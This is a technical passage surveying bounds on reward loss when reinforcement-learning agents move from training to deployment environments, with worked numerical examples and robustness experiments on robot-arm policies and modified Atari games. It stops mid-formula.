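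For the machine that always runs fast, ε_R = 0, ε_P = δ and γ = 0.99, so the limit is 0.99δ/0.0001 = 9,900δ.

| Failure probability δ | Limit from the simulation lemma | True loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 |
| 0.5 | 4,950 | 98.0 |

The bound is close to the true loss for very small changes. Once δ exceeds about 0.0101, the bound is greater than 100, which is the most reward the agent can lose.

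Published versions of the lemma use different constants, partly because some measure the difference between transitions by the L1 distance. This is the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is twice the total variation, so the constant is half as large. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) uses the L1 distance and therefore has an extra 2 in the denominator of its constant. *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* (2026) uses the constant 2γRmax/(1 − γ)². If its distance is total variation, this constant is right for rewards between −Rmax and Rmax, but twice as large as necessary for rewards between 0 and Rmax.

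### A limit that cannot be improved

The simulation lemma overestimates large losses because it counts the same probability more than once. For example, it keeps adding the chance that a machine fails, even in cases where the machine has already failed. With ε_P = 0.01, it in effect adds 0.01 to the difference between the two environments at every step. After 200 steps the total would be 2, although total variation can't exceed 1.

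Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, track the overlap instead. Both environments begin in the same state, so their overlap is 1. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε_P of it, which leaves at least (1 − ε_P)^t after t steps. With ε_P = 0.01, this is still 0.13 after 200 steps. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected rewards at step t differ by at most ε_R on the shared probability and by at most 1 on the rest. Adding up the discounted differences gives

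|V₁(s) − V₂(s)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_P)).

Lobel and Parr state this with the L1 distance, so ε_P here is half of their ε_T. For the machine, the formula becomes 100 − 1/(1 − 0.99(1 − δ)), which equals the true loss in every row of the table. They prove that no smaller limit is possible by constructing two environments that reach it. In one, a state with reward 1 always leads back to itself. In the other, it sometimes leads to a state with reward 0 that the agent can never leave. With ε_R = 0, this is the machine in fast mode.

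The formula also shows that changed transitions reduce reward by no more than lowering the discount factor from γ to γ(1 − ε_P) would. The simulation lemma is the formula's best linear approximation for small ε_R and ε_P. In an undiscounted run of 100 steps with ε_P = 0.01, Lobel and Parr's bound is 36.6, which equals the machine's true loss, while the simulation lemma's bound is 49.5.

### Regret and the states a policy visits

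The same result limits regret. Suppose a policy is the best one for the training environment. Its regret in deployment is the sum of three differences:

- the deployment-best policy's return in deployment minus its return in training;
- the deployment-best policy's return in training minus the training-best policy's return in training, which can't be positive;
- the training-best policy's return in training minus its return in deployment.

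Regret is therefore at most twice the limit on the change in return, as Lobel and Parr show. For the machine with δ = 0.01, this bound is 99.5, but the true regret is 29.7. "Careful" earns 80 in both environments, so the three differences are 0, 80 − 100 = −20 and 49.7, which add up to 29.7.

A bound based on the largest one-step difference ignores which actions the policy takes. If ε_P covers both modes, the simulation lemma gives a bound of 99 on a careful machine's loss, even though the shift doesn't affect that machine. A version of the lemma in Foster and Rakhlin's book adds up the one-step differences at the states and actions the policy visits. For a careful machine, the sum is 0. A fast machine spends a discounted total of 50.25 steps working in deployment, each with a difference of 0.01 and a maximum loss of 100. With one more step of discounting, the bound is 0.99 × 50.25 × 0.01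 × 100 = 49.7, which again equals the true loss.

This precision requires knowing which states the policy visits in deployment. Counting visits in training instead gives 99 again, because the machine never fails there and its discounted total of working steps is 100.

*Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (Rigter, Jiang and Posner, 2023) bounds regret using total variation averaged over the visits that two policies make in a learned model. One policy is the best for the model, and the other is the best for the real environment. The constant in the bound is 2γ/(1 − γ)², so the bound is 198 for the machine with δ = 0.01. The derivation above gives a bound with half that constant.

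Dann and colleagues instead average KL divergence over a policy's visits, because standard methods for training a simulator minimise it. Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), uses KL divergence to bound total variation, but the bound is loose. At δ = 0.01, the KL divergence from the training transitions to the deployment transitions is also about 0.01, which gives an upper bound of 0.07 on total variation, seven times the true figure.

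### A bound from Wasserstein distance

The simulation lemma uses total variation, which reaches its maximum of 1 even if a robot's arm stops a millimetre from its old position. A bound based on Wasserstein distance can account for the size of the change, but it requires assuming that nearby states have similar values.

Qian and colleagues prove such a bound for runs of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1:

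gap ≤ L_s·H·W₁(starting states) + H²·L_s·(L_p + 1)·W₁(dynamics).

W₁(dynamics) is the largest Wasserstein distance between the next-state distributions in training and deployment, over all states and actions. The constants L_s and L_p come from two smoothness assumptions. The first is that the value of an action changes by at most L_s per unit of distance between states. The second is that the distance between the states reached in training and those reached in deployment grows by at most L_p·W₁(dynamics) per step. The second assumption is strong because W₁(dynamics) is 0 when only the starting states differ, so the distance can't grow at all. An unstable system, in which small differences grow, violates this assumption.

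The "gap" on the left, which Qian and colleagues call the extrinsic rational gap, measures differences in action values, not lost return. At each step, it compares an action's average value in deployment with its average value in training, where "value" means the reward obtainable if every later action is the best one. The gap is the sum of the largest difference at each of the H steps. Since up to H − h + 1 rewards remain at step h, the sum can be as large as H(H + 1)/2, or 5,050 for a run of 100 steps.

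The machine shows how loose the bound can be. Let the distance between "working" and "broken" be 1. Over 100 steps, a working machine is worth up to 100 and a broken one 0, so L_s = 100. The chance of being broken grows by at most δ per step, so L_p = 1 is enough. With δ = 0.01 and the same starting state, the bound is

100² × 100 × 2 × 0.01 = 20,000.

The maximum return is 100, and the gap itself can't exceed 5,050. At one failure in 10,000 steps, the bound is 200, still twice the maximum return.

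Qian and colleagues tested the predicted direction of the effect on two small grid tasks, Taxi and Cliff Walking. They trained agents with DQN, a standard algorithm that uses a neural network to estimate each action's value. During training, a random action replaced the agent's choice with a probability of 0%, 10%, 30%, 50% or 70%. They then evaluated the agents without random replacement. Over five runs per setting, the gap between the agents' deployment and training errors increased with the replacement probability.

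This agrees with the theory but is weak evidence for the formula. The measured difference includes error from limited training as well as error from the shift, and more random actions may also make learning harder. The results also vary considerably between runs. With 10% interference, the difference was 35 ± 23 in Taxi and 207 ± 27 in Cliff Walking.

### Smooth dynamics

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning*, allow small differences to grow. They treat each next state as a function of the present state, the action and some random noise, then compare two runs with the same noise. If the next state changes by at most L_t1 per unit of change in the state and L_t2 per unit of change in the action, and the action changes by at most L_π per unit of change in the state, then one step multiplies the distance between the runs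 by at most

ν = L_t1 + L_t2·L_π.

If deployment moves the starting state by at most ε, the runs are at most εν^t apart after t steps. If deployment instead shifts every next state by at most ζ, each step multiplies the existing distance by at most ν and adds at most ζ, so the distance after t steps is at most ζ(1 + ν + … + ν^(t−1)). If reward changes by at most L_r per unit of distance, the loss is at most L_r times the discounted sum of these distances. The table shows the bounds for 100 steps without discounting, with L_r = 1 and shifts of 0.01.

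| Largest growth factor ν | Limit when the starting state moves | Limit when every transition shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 49.5 |
| 1.1 | 1,378 | 13,770 |

With ν = 0.9, the effect of the starting state fades, and a shift in the dynamics lowers the reward by about the same amount at every step. With ν = 1.1, both limits are too large to be useful after 100 steps.

Wang and colleagues ran simulations with randomly generated linear dynamics. When they increased the shift in the starting state from 1 to 1,000, the difference between training and test reward stayed between about 0.5 and 0.7. The same increase in the transition shift raised the difference from 11 to 73,300, which they attribute to errors that accumulate over the run. Their theorem doesn't apply to environments with separate states, like the machine, where a tiny change in probability can switch the next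 state from "working" to "broken".

For runs with no fixed end, discounting has to outweigh the growth in distance. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves a bound for deterministic environments that requires γL_f(1 + L_π) to be below 1, where L_f limits how much the next state changes with the state and action. With γ = 0.99, the bound therefore applies only if each step increases the distance between two runs by less than about 1%. If L_f(1 + L_π) is 0.9 and reward changes by at most 1 per unit of distance between states, a shift of 0.01 in every transition reduces discounted reward by at most 9.1. If L_f(1 + L_π) is 1, the limit is 99, the same as the simulation lemma gives for the machine.

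### Changed observations

A new background or camera angle can change a robot's actions even if the physical world stays the same. Lyu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, study agents with an encoder, a part of the network that turns each image into a list of numbers, from which the policy chooses an action. Suppose the new images move these numbers by at most ϱ. The action then changes by at most L_π·ϱ, where L_π now measures how strongly the action depends on the encoder's output. If reward changes by at most L_r per unit of change in the action, the loss over T + 1 steps is at most

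L_r·L_π·ϱ·(1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ).

The limit depends on the encoder's output rather than on the images. If changing the background doesn't change that output, ϱ is 0 and the agent loses no reward, even if most of the pixels change.

The horizon enters only once because the derivation compares rewards along the same sequence of states. The derivation therefore leaves out compounding error, which arises because a different action usually leads to a different next state. We can include this error by treating the changed action as a shift in the dynamics of size ζ = L_t2·L_π·ϱ and adding Wang and colleagues' bound for such a shift. For 100 undiscounted steps with ϱ = 0.01 and all the constants equal to 1, the observation term is 1. If ν is also 1, the additional term is 49.5. Lyu and colleagues' combined bound includes terms for shifts in the starting state and the dynamics, but these terms cover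 only shifts in the environment itself.

### What would prove a collapse

These inequalities limit how much return can change, but none sets a minimum loss. Wang and colleagues note that good performance isn't guaranteed when the test environment is drastically different, but that doesn't mean the agent will fail. Dann and colleagues describe an environment with a television showing static in the background. A simulator without the static produces very different observations, yet every policy earns the same return in both.

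The same point holds if a fault in fast mode permanently switches the machine to a backup mode instead of breaking it. The backup mode also exists in training, but the machine never enters it there. With γ = 0.99 and a fault probability of 0.1 per step, the return depends on what the backup mode earns.

| Reward per step in backup mode | ε_P | Largest possible loss | Return in deployment | True loss |
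|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 90.8 | 9.2 | 90.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 90.8 | 54.6 | 45.4 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 90.8 | 100 | 0 |

The distance between training and deployment is the same in each row. To prove a collapse, we need an upper limit on what the policy earns after it leaves familiar conditions, and a minimum probability that it leaves them. If a working machine has at least a 10% chance of a fault at every step and earns nothing after a fault, its return can't exceed 9.2. The largest one-step difference, ε_P, doesn't give us this minimum probability, because it may occur at a state or action that the policy avoids.

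For a shift in the mix of environments, the missing premise is the third one in the overlap argument, that the policy earns at most the default level b on the new part of the deployment distribution. With an overlap of 0.1, Vmax = 100 and b = 5, the policy's return in deployment is then at most 14.5, so a policy that earned 90 in training must lose at least 75.5. Without this premise, the mixture bound still limits the loss to 90, but the loss could be zero.

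## When a similarity measure misleads

An agent can lose no reward after a shift that looks large, or most of its reward after one that looks small. An overlap of 0.1, for example, occurred both with no loss and with a loss of 85.5 out of 100. Measures that compare rewards and dynamics are misleading in the same two ways.

### Large distance, no harm

Suppose a screen next to the two-action machine shows a random picture at each step, and deployment uses an entirely new set of pictures. If the picture counts as part of the state, no next state in training matches one in deployment. The largest one-step difference, ε_P, is therefore 1, and the simulation lemma allows a loss of up to 9,900. But a machine that always runs fast still earns 100, because the pictures affect neither its actions nor its rewards. A policy that had learned to respond to the screen could lose a lot of reward from the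 same shift.

KL divergence also does not account for rewards. *Equivalence Between Wasserstein and Value-Aware Loss for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the extreme case in which every state has the same value. A model with randomly chosen transitions then causes no error in the predicted values, however large its divergence from the true transitions.

A bisimulation metric doesn't depend on the pictures, but it can overstate the difference between states in another way. Suppose action a always earns 1 in one state and 0 in another, action b does the reverse, and neither action leaves the state. With γ = 0.9, both states are worth 10 to an agent that picks the right action in each. The bisimulation distance between them is also 10, the largest possible. That equals the difference in value for an agent that always takes a, but it is far too large for an agent that can tell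 the states apart. *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, 2019) uses a similar example to show that the metric can be too pessimistic.

### Small distance, great harm

The 1% failure rate in fast mode halved the machine's return only because the failure was permanent. If a technician always repaired a broken machine within one step, ε_P would still be 0.01, but the return would fall by about 1 point.

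The loss also depends on which mode fails. The table compares a 1% failure rate added to "fast" with the same rate added to "careful".

| Mode that can fail in deployment | ε_P | Bisimulation distance | Loss of "fast" | Loss of "careful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.01 | 49.7 | 49.7 | 0 |
| Careful | 0.01 | 49.7 | 0 | 39.8 |

Each distance has the same value in both rows because it is based on the worst action. However, a machine that always runs fast loses half its return in one case and nothing in the other. The loss therefore depends on the policy as well as the two environments, so no single number calculated from the environments alone can equal the loss for every policy.

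If fast mode instead failed 1% of the time in training and never in deployment, both distances would stay the same, but the return of "fast" would rise from 50.3 to 100. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) finds a similar asymmetry for safety limits, where a gap between a simulator and the real environment reduces a policy's safety margin only when the simulator is optimistic.

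### Weak and Strong Proximity

In longer tasks, an agent may be unable to find a policy that works in every environment, even if the environments are nearly identical and such a policy exists. *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* (Malik, Li and Ravikumar, 2021) proves this for runs of H steps in which the total reward never exceeds 1, and defines two kinds of similarity.

**Weak Proximity** requires environments to share their states and actions, with rewards that differ by at most ξ_r and transition kernels that differ by at most ξ_tr in total variation. It also requires that a single policy, from the common starting state, earn within α of the best possible return in every environment.

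**Strong Proximity** requires that policy to be within α of the best from every state, including states it would never reach itself.

Malik and colleagues illustrate Weak Proximity with a robot that has several tasks. The robot can complete each task by reaching any one of several goals, but only one goal is common to all the tasks. A policy that heads for the common goal always succeeds.

One version of the simulation lemma limits the difference in a policy's return between two environments to H(ξ_r + ξ_tr), where H is the horizon and ξ_r and ξ_tr measure how much the rewards and transitions differ. With H = 100, ξ_r = 0.0001 and identical transitions, the limit is 0.01, so a policy trained in one environment works in all of them. With ξ_r = 0.02, the limit is 2, which is more than the maximum return.

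Malik and colleagues show that the problem can become extremely hard once the differences are of order 1/H. Their construction has three parts:

1. The agent moves down a binary tree with H levels, choosing one of two branches at each step. The transitions are deterministic and the same in every environment. Halfway down, there are 2^(H/2−1) separate subtrees.
2. One path, whose location the agent doesn't know, pays in every environment. Its later steps each earn a small reward of order 1/H, and these add up to 1.
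3. Each subtree that doesn't contain this path has a different path worth 1. The position of that path changes from one environment to the next.

Any single environment is easy to solve. The agent picks a subtree, searches a manageable number of states until it finds one that gives a reward, and follows the rewards to the bottom. But the path it finds almost certainly gives rewards only in that environment. The average return of such a path over all the environments is at most 2/H, so with H = 100 the agent's return falls from 1 to at most 0.02.

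To do better, the agent must find the one unusual subtree. With H = 100, there are about 560 trillion subtrees. Malik and colleagues state that the number of queries must grow at least as fast as the smaller of |A|^H and 2^d, where |A| is the number of actions and d is the number of features that describe a state and action. In this construction, checking the subtrees one at a time takes about 2^(H/2) queries, which is still exponential in H but with a smaller exponent than the theorem gives. The difficulty remains even if the agent can test any state without travelling to it.

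A second construction keeps the rewards identical but changes the transitions, using the same kind of permanent failure as the machine. After the agent has chosen a path, most paths have a 10/H chance at each step of dropping it into a worthless state. With H = 1,000, the risk is 1% on each of 500 steps, so only about 0.7% of runs on these paths avoid that state.

Under Strong Proximity, Malik and colleagues give an algorithm, GenRL, that finds a good common policy efficiently. It requires deterministic transitions that are the same in every environment, and a way to estimate the best return available from any state to within β. At each step, GenRL does the following:

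1. It samples n environments and tries every action in each.
2. It adds the immediate reward to the estimated best return from the next state.
3. It averages these totals over the environments and keeps the action with the highest average.

If each step uses n = (H²/η²) ln(2H|A|/p) environments, then with probability at least 1 − p the resulting policy's average return is within η + 3αH + 3βH of the best possible. For H = 10, two actions, η = 0.1 and p = 0.05, n is about 67,000. This is a lot, but n grows far more slowly with H than the size of an exhaustive search does.

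GenRL would fail on the tree. In every environment, each action at the first step leads to some path worth 1, so the actions' averages are equal. Strong Proximity rules out this failure because it requires an action that is good in each environment to lead to a state from which one policy is good in all of them.

The difference in rewards, ξ_r, doesn't appear in GenRL's guarantee, so rewards may differ greatly between environments without harm, while in the tree a difference of order 1/H is enough to make learning intractable. These worst-case results about artificial environments don't show that ordinary tasks are this hard. The positive result is also narrow. With H = 100 and β = 0.01, the term 3βH is 3, so the guarantee is uninformative for a return that can't exceed 1. Malik and colleagues prove that a better algorithm could reduce the dependence on β by at most a logarithmic factor.

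### Similar inputs and a shared predictor

Related results exist for domain adaptation, the problem of training a predictor on one distribution for use on another. Predicting a label is a one-step task with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, so a higher error rate means less reward. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) consider a learner that has labelled examples from training but only unlabelled inputs from deployment. They show that neither similar inputs nor the existence of one predictor that does well on both distributions is enough by itself to ensure low error in deployment.

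Consider predictors that answer 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. Suppose the training inputs are 0.01, 0.03, …, 0.99, all with label 0, and the deployment inputs are 0.00, 0.02, …, 0.98, all with label 1. The shares of the two sets that fall in any interval differ by at most 0.02, so by this measure the inputs are very similar. But a predictor with a threshold of 0 labels every training input correctly and every deployment input incorrectly. The rule connecting inputs to labels hasn't changed, since no input occurs in both sets. The similarity doesn't prevent the loss because no threshold works well for both sets.

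Now suppose a good shared predictor exists but the inputs differ. The training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere. The deployment inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1 and have label 1. A threshold of 1 has an error of 20% in training and 0% in deployment. But a learner that minimises training error picks 0.7, which has an error of 10% in training and 100% in deployment.

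Reweighting the training examples by the density ratio solves this problem, because the learner then considers only inputs above 0.9. But if the deployment labels were 0 instead, the original threshold of 0.7 would be right every time and the reweighted one would be wrong every time. The unlabelled inputs are identical in the two cases, so the learner can't use them to decide whether to reweight.

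Ben-David and colleagues generalize these examples with a proof that covers every learner. They construct two labelling rules that agree on all the training inputs and disagree on all the deployment inputs, so additional training examples don't help the learner tell the rules apart. Whatever predictor the learner chooses, its deployment error rates under the two rules add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more.

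Together, the two conditions are sufficient to limit how much error changes between training and deployment. Let d be twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the training and deployment distributions assign to any region where two predictors disagree. For threshold predictors, these regions are intervals. Let λ be the smallest sum of training and deployment error that any single predictor achieves. Then any predictor's error changes by at most d + λ. For example, if d = 0.04 and λ = 0.05, a predictor with 3% training error has at most 12% deployment error. The learner can estimate d from unlabelled inputs, but needs deployment labels to estimate λ.

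Some methods try to make d small by learning features that have the same distribution in training and deployment. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample in which matching features and low training error still lead to failure, and proves that matching can be harmful when the proportions of the labels change. Suppose label 1 applies to 20% of cases in training and 60% in deployment. If the features have identical distributions, a predictor that uses them must predict label 1 equally often in both settings, so its error rates in training and deployment add up to at least 40%.

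Stronger assumptions can make adaptation possible, but it may still require many examples. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* that the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, even when the training and deployment distributions are very closely related. But in some settings, most of these examples can be unlabelled inputs from deployment, which often cost much less than labelled ones.

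### Weighting by policy and value

Researchers usually respond to these problems by measuring only the differences that matter for the policy in use. Castro proves that the policy-dependent bisimulation distance between two states is at least as large as the difference between their values under that policy.

An exact formula is also available. Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, use a form of the simulation lemma that is an equation rather than a limit. If M₁ is the training environment and M₂ the deployment environment, then

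A similarity measure can mislead when it weights all differences between two environments equally, because some affect an agent's reward far more than others. Suppose a fixed policy π moves from its training environment M₁ to a changed environment M₂ with the same starting states and discount factor γ. Its expected discounted return J changes by J(π; M₂) − J(π; M₁) = Σ n₂(s, a) · [R₂(s, a) − R₁(s, a) + γ Σ (P₂(s′ | s, a) − P₁(s′ | s, a)) V₁(s′)], where R is the reward, P is the transition probability, V₁ is the policy's value function in M₁, and n₂(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s in M₂. A measure that averages the differences in R and P over all state-action pairs leaves out n₂ and V₁. It can therefore rate two environments as similar even though the agent loses a lot of reward, if the few pairs that changed are ones the policy visits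 often.

Here n₂(s, a) is the discounted number of times π takes action a in state s in deployment, and V₁(s′) is the value of the next state under π in training. A changed transition affects the result only if the policy encounters it and the new next state has a different value from the old one.

For the machine with a backup mode, a fault rate of 0.1 in fast mode gave an ε_P of 0.1 whether the backup mode earned 0, 0.5 or 1 per step. The loss, however, depends on what the backup mode earns. A machine that always runs fast spends a discounted 9.17 steps working before a fault. The backup mode is worth 0, 50 or 100, compared with 100 for a working machine, so each of those steps changes the value by −9.9, −4.95 or 0. Multiplying by 9.17 gives the true losses of 90.8, 45.4 and 0.

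n₂ describes how the policy behaves in deployment, which the measure was supposed to help predict. An equivalent formula uses visits from training instead, but it requires the policy's values in deployment. If engineers can run the policy in the new environment to measure either quantity, they can average its rewards directly and don't need a distance.

Limits on the missing quantities can replace measurements, with some loss of accuracy. Dann and colleagues recommend distances weighted by visits and value, but describe a "chicken-and-egg problem" in which guaranteeing that a simulator is accurate for a policy requires data that already covers the states the policy will visit. Their solution is to train a second policy that seeks out the simulator's largest errors, then collect more data where it goes. This requires access to the real environment.

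Measures that weight errors by value can also mislead when the true values are unknown. *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two ways to measure value-weighted error in this case. One takes the largest error over a class of possible value functions. If that class contains all functions that change by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance, the result is a multiple of the Wasserstein distance, which does not depend on the policy's actual values. The other uses the agent's current value estimates, which may be poor in unfamiliar states.

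Estimating a value-weighted distance from samples can also bias the result. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, analyse a family of such measures, including one used by the game-playing system MuZero. Suppose the next state is worth 0 or 100 with equal probability. If we draw one next state from a perfect model and one from the environment, the average squared difference in value is 5,000. A model that always predicts a state worth 50 scores 2,500, so it looks better even though the state it predicts never occurs. Voelcker and colleagues correct this by drawing several samples from the model and subtracting the variance of their values. Both models then score 2,500, which is correct because both predict the right average value.

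A model can also help choose between policies when its estimates of their returns are wrong, because errors common to all the policies cancel out. Ariq and Ahmad trained 45 policies for each of two simulated robots and compared their real returns with a learned model's predictions. For the walking robot, the real returns ranged from 24 to 171 and the predicted ones from 25 to 137, but the model still ordered about 90% of the pairs of policies correctly. For the running robot, it ordered about 98% correctly.

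Confirming such a ranking took many more real runs. With 64 real runs, Ariq and Ahmad's method certified the best policy in 13.2% of trials for the running robot and in none for the walking robot, partly because its confidence intervals are very conservative. The model also became less reliable when the policies changed. After ten policies per robot were trained further inside the model, their real returns fell by an average of 22.4 for the running robot and 28.5 for the walking robot, while their predicted returns fell by only 4.6 and 17.5. One policy's real return dropped from 328.8 to 150.0 while its predicted return rose from 371.6 to 372.9. A distance that was accurate for a policy may therefore be wrong once that policy is trained further, even if neither environment has changed.

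## Experiments with game-playing agents and robots

A bound gives the maximum reward an agent can lose after a shift, but measuring the actual loss requires testing the agent. Robot simulators and video games suit these tests because researchers can change one thing at a time, keep the trained policy frozen and score thousands of runs automatically.

### Robot arms in 2025

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks for robot arms, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Most of the policies tested on it are vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. By 2025, many of them succeeded in more than 90% of runs. But LIBERO's test tasks differ from its training tasks only in the objects' starting positions, and those differences are too small to see.

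In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) made larger changes to the objects' appearance and positions, the wording of the instructions, the tasks and the background. They tested the open-source model OpenVLA and two models from the company Physical Intelligence, pi0 and pi0.5. In one group of tasks, moving the objects reduced the success rate to zero for OpenVLA and pi0 and to 38% for pi0.5. In a separate test, they moved an object step by step away from its usual place. OpenVLA and pi0 always failed once it was more than 0.2 units away, and pi0.5's success rate reached zero at about 0.4 units.

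The models' failures suggest that they had memorised movements. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the salad dressing with a tin of soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing, the arm reached for its usual place and grasped at the air. Replacing the instruction with "xxx" hardly changed the movement. A model could put a bowl on a stove and could turn on a stove, but it failed when one instruction combined the two tasks.

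In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change and found that modest changes could reduce success from 95% to below 30%. A new camera angle and a new starting pose for the arm reduced success the most. Pi0 succeeded in 94.2% of ordinary runs, but in only 15.8% with a new camera angle and 6.6% with a new starting pose. A second camera on the robot's wrist helped with the new camera angle, since the test moved only the main camera. OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, succeeded in 59.7% of these runs, while a variant without the wrist camera succeeded in 16.8%.

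Rewording the instructions reduced success less than most other changes did, because the models could often ignore the instructions without losing reward, not because they understood language well. In ordinary runs, the scene alone was often enough to identify the task. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one group of tasks with no instruction at all. When Fei and colleagues asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to go for the original object.

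Fei and colleagues also replaced every camera image with a black frame, and success fell to nearly zero. A policy that gets no visual information is close to one that ignores its observations, so the default level in these tasks is probably near zero too.

### Robot arms in 2026

Newer models lose less when the environment changes. In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model called ABot-M0 on LIBERO. It succeeded in 96.75% of the standard runs and, without extra training, in 80.03% of runs on LIBERO-Plus. The table compares it with the 2025 models. OpenVLA-OFT had the highest average of the ten across the seven changes.

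| Change | Average of ten 2025 models | OpenVLA-OFT (2025) | ABot-M0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6% | 97.1% | 96.8% |
| Camera angle | 28.5% | 59.7% | 65.7% |
| Robot's starting pose | 30.5% | 37.2% | 60.8% |
| Sensor noise | 50.8% | 76.7% | 90.2% |
| Object layout | 60.9% | 77.1% | 79.1% |
| Lighting | 61.0% | 85.8% | 94.9% |
| Wording | 65.3% | 81.5% | 83.9% |
| Background | 67.5% | 92.4% | 94.1% |

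ABot-M0 improved most over OpenVLA-OFT on new starting poses, although these remain the hardest change for it. Small differences in the table mean little, because two groups ran the tests separately and Ma and colleagues ran each of the 10,030 variants only once.

Progress on LIBERO-PRO has been slower. In *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) found that pi0.5 succeeded in 26.8% of runs with moved objects and 24.8% with changed tasks, while their own model reached 39.3% and 37.1%. Both models scored far higher when only the objects' appearance or the wording changed. Moved objects and changed tasks require new movements, but Wu and colleagues warn that a policy can pass the appearance and wording tests by replaying nearly the same movements.

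The newest study, *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, November 2026), tested seven models under a wider range of faults, with 22 disturbances that included blurred images, misleading text, faulty joint readings and delayed commands. The models succeeded in 79% to 97% of ordinary runs and 40% to 63% of disturbed ones. Each kept between a half and two-thirds of its usual success rate. Covering part of the image did the most harm, cutting success to 33% of the usual rate on average, while adding irrelevant objects to the scene cut it to 78%.

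Success rates in ordinary runs were a poor guide to success rates in disturbed runs. AVA-VLA and GR00T-N1.7 both succeeded in 95% of ordinary runs, but in 50% and 57% of disturbed runs, respectively.

These results support the claim that reward falls to the default level for some shifts but not others. OpenVLA's success fell to zero when the object moved far enough, while OpenVLA-OFT lost less than five points when the background changed, even though overlap is zero for both a moved object and a repainted table.

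### Simplified Atari games

An agent may fail after a shift simply because the new task is harder. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tried to rule this out by making tasks easier. Their software, HackAtari, changes values in the memory of an Atari game while it runs. For example, it can stop the cars on a road the player has to cross, or remove the enemies.

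In the original version of Pong, the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height. Earlier work had found that trained agents rely on this shortcut. Blüml and colleagues made the opponent stand still whenever the ball was moving toward the agent, so the agent could no longer infer the ball's height from the paddle. The ball behaved as before. In games played to 21 points, an agent trained with DQN went from winning by 19 points to losing by 15.

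The table gives typical scores before and after five changes, for agents trained with three standard algorithms.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still as the ball approaches the agent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved by three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
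| StarGunner: flying enemies stand still | 59,269 → 235,031 | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

Some agents benefited from an easier game, as DQN and IMPALA did in StarGunner, but every type of agent lost performance overall. Even IMPALA, the most robust agent that learned from pixels, lost more than half of its advantage over random play in 10 of 15 games. The results don't show why IMPALA did better, because it differs from the other agents in both how it learns and how it collects data.

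Agents called SCoBots use decision trees to choose actions, based on a list of the objects on the screen and their positions. They lost less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. Colour changes had little effect on agents that used such lists, but changes to the game rules still caused large losses.

A change to the environment can lower an agent's score by reducing the reward available. In Kangaroo, the player earns points for punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching a baby kangaroo, so even the best policy may score lower once the monkeys are removed. But the PPO agent typically scored nothing, even though the fruit and the baby were still there. Blüml and colleagues note that agents in this game favour fighting enemies over rescuing the baby.

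A study with 128 people tested whether the changes made the games easier. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and the changed version for another 15. Scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where it altered the maze.

This comparison favours the people because they could keep learning during the final 15 minutes and had more practice by then, while the agents' policies were frozen. But the agents had far more experience of the original games, with 200 million frames each, or about 39 days of continuous play at 60 frames per second. The study is good evidence that the changed games weren't harder to play, but weaker evidence of how well people do on their first attempt at a changed game.

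### Training with and without noise

HackAtari has no common scale for the size of its changes. Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, built small versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout in which they could control the distance between environments. They worked out the probability of every possible next state and then added random noise to these probabilities:

new probability = (|S|·p + δ)/(|S| + Σδ),

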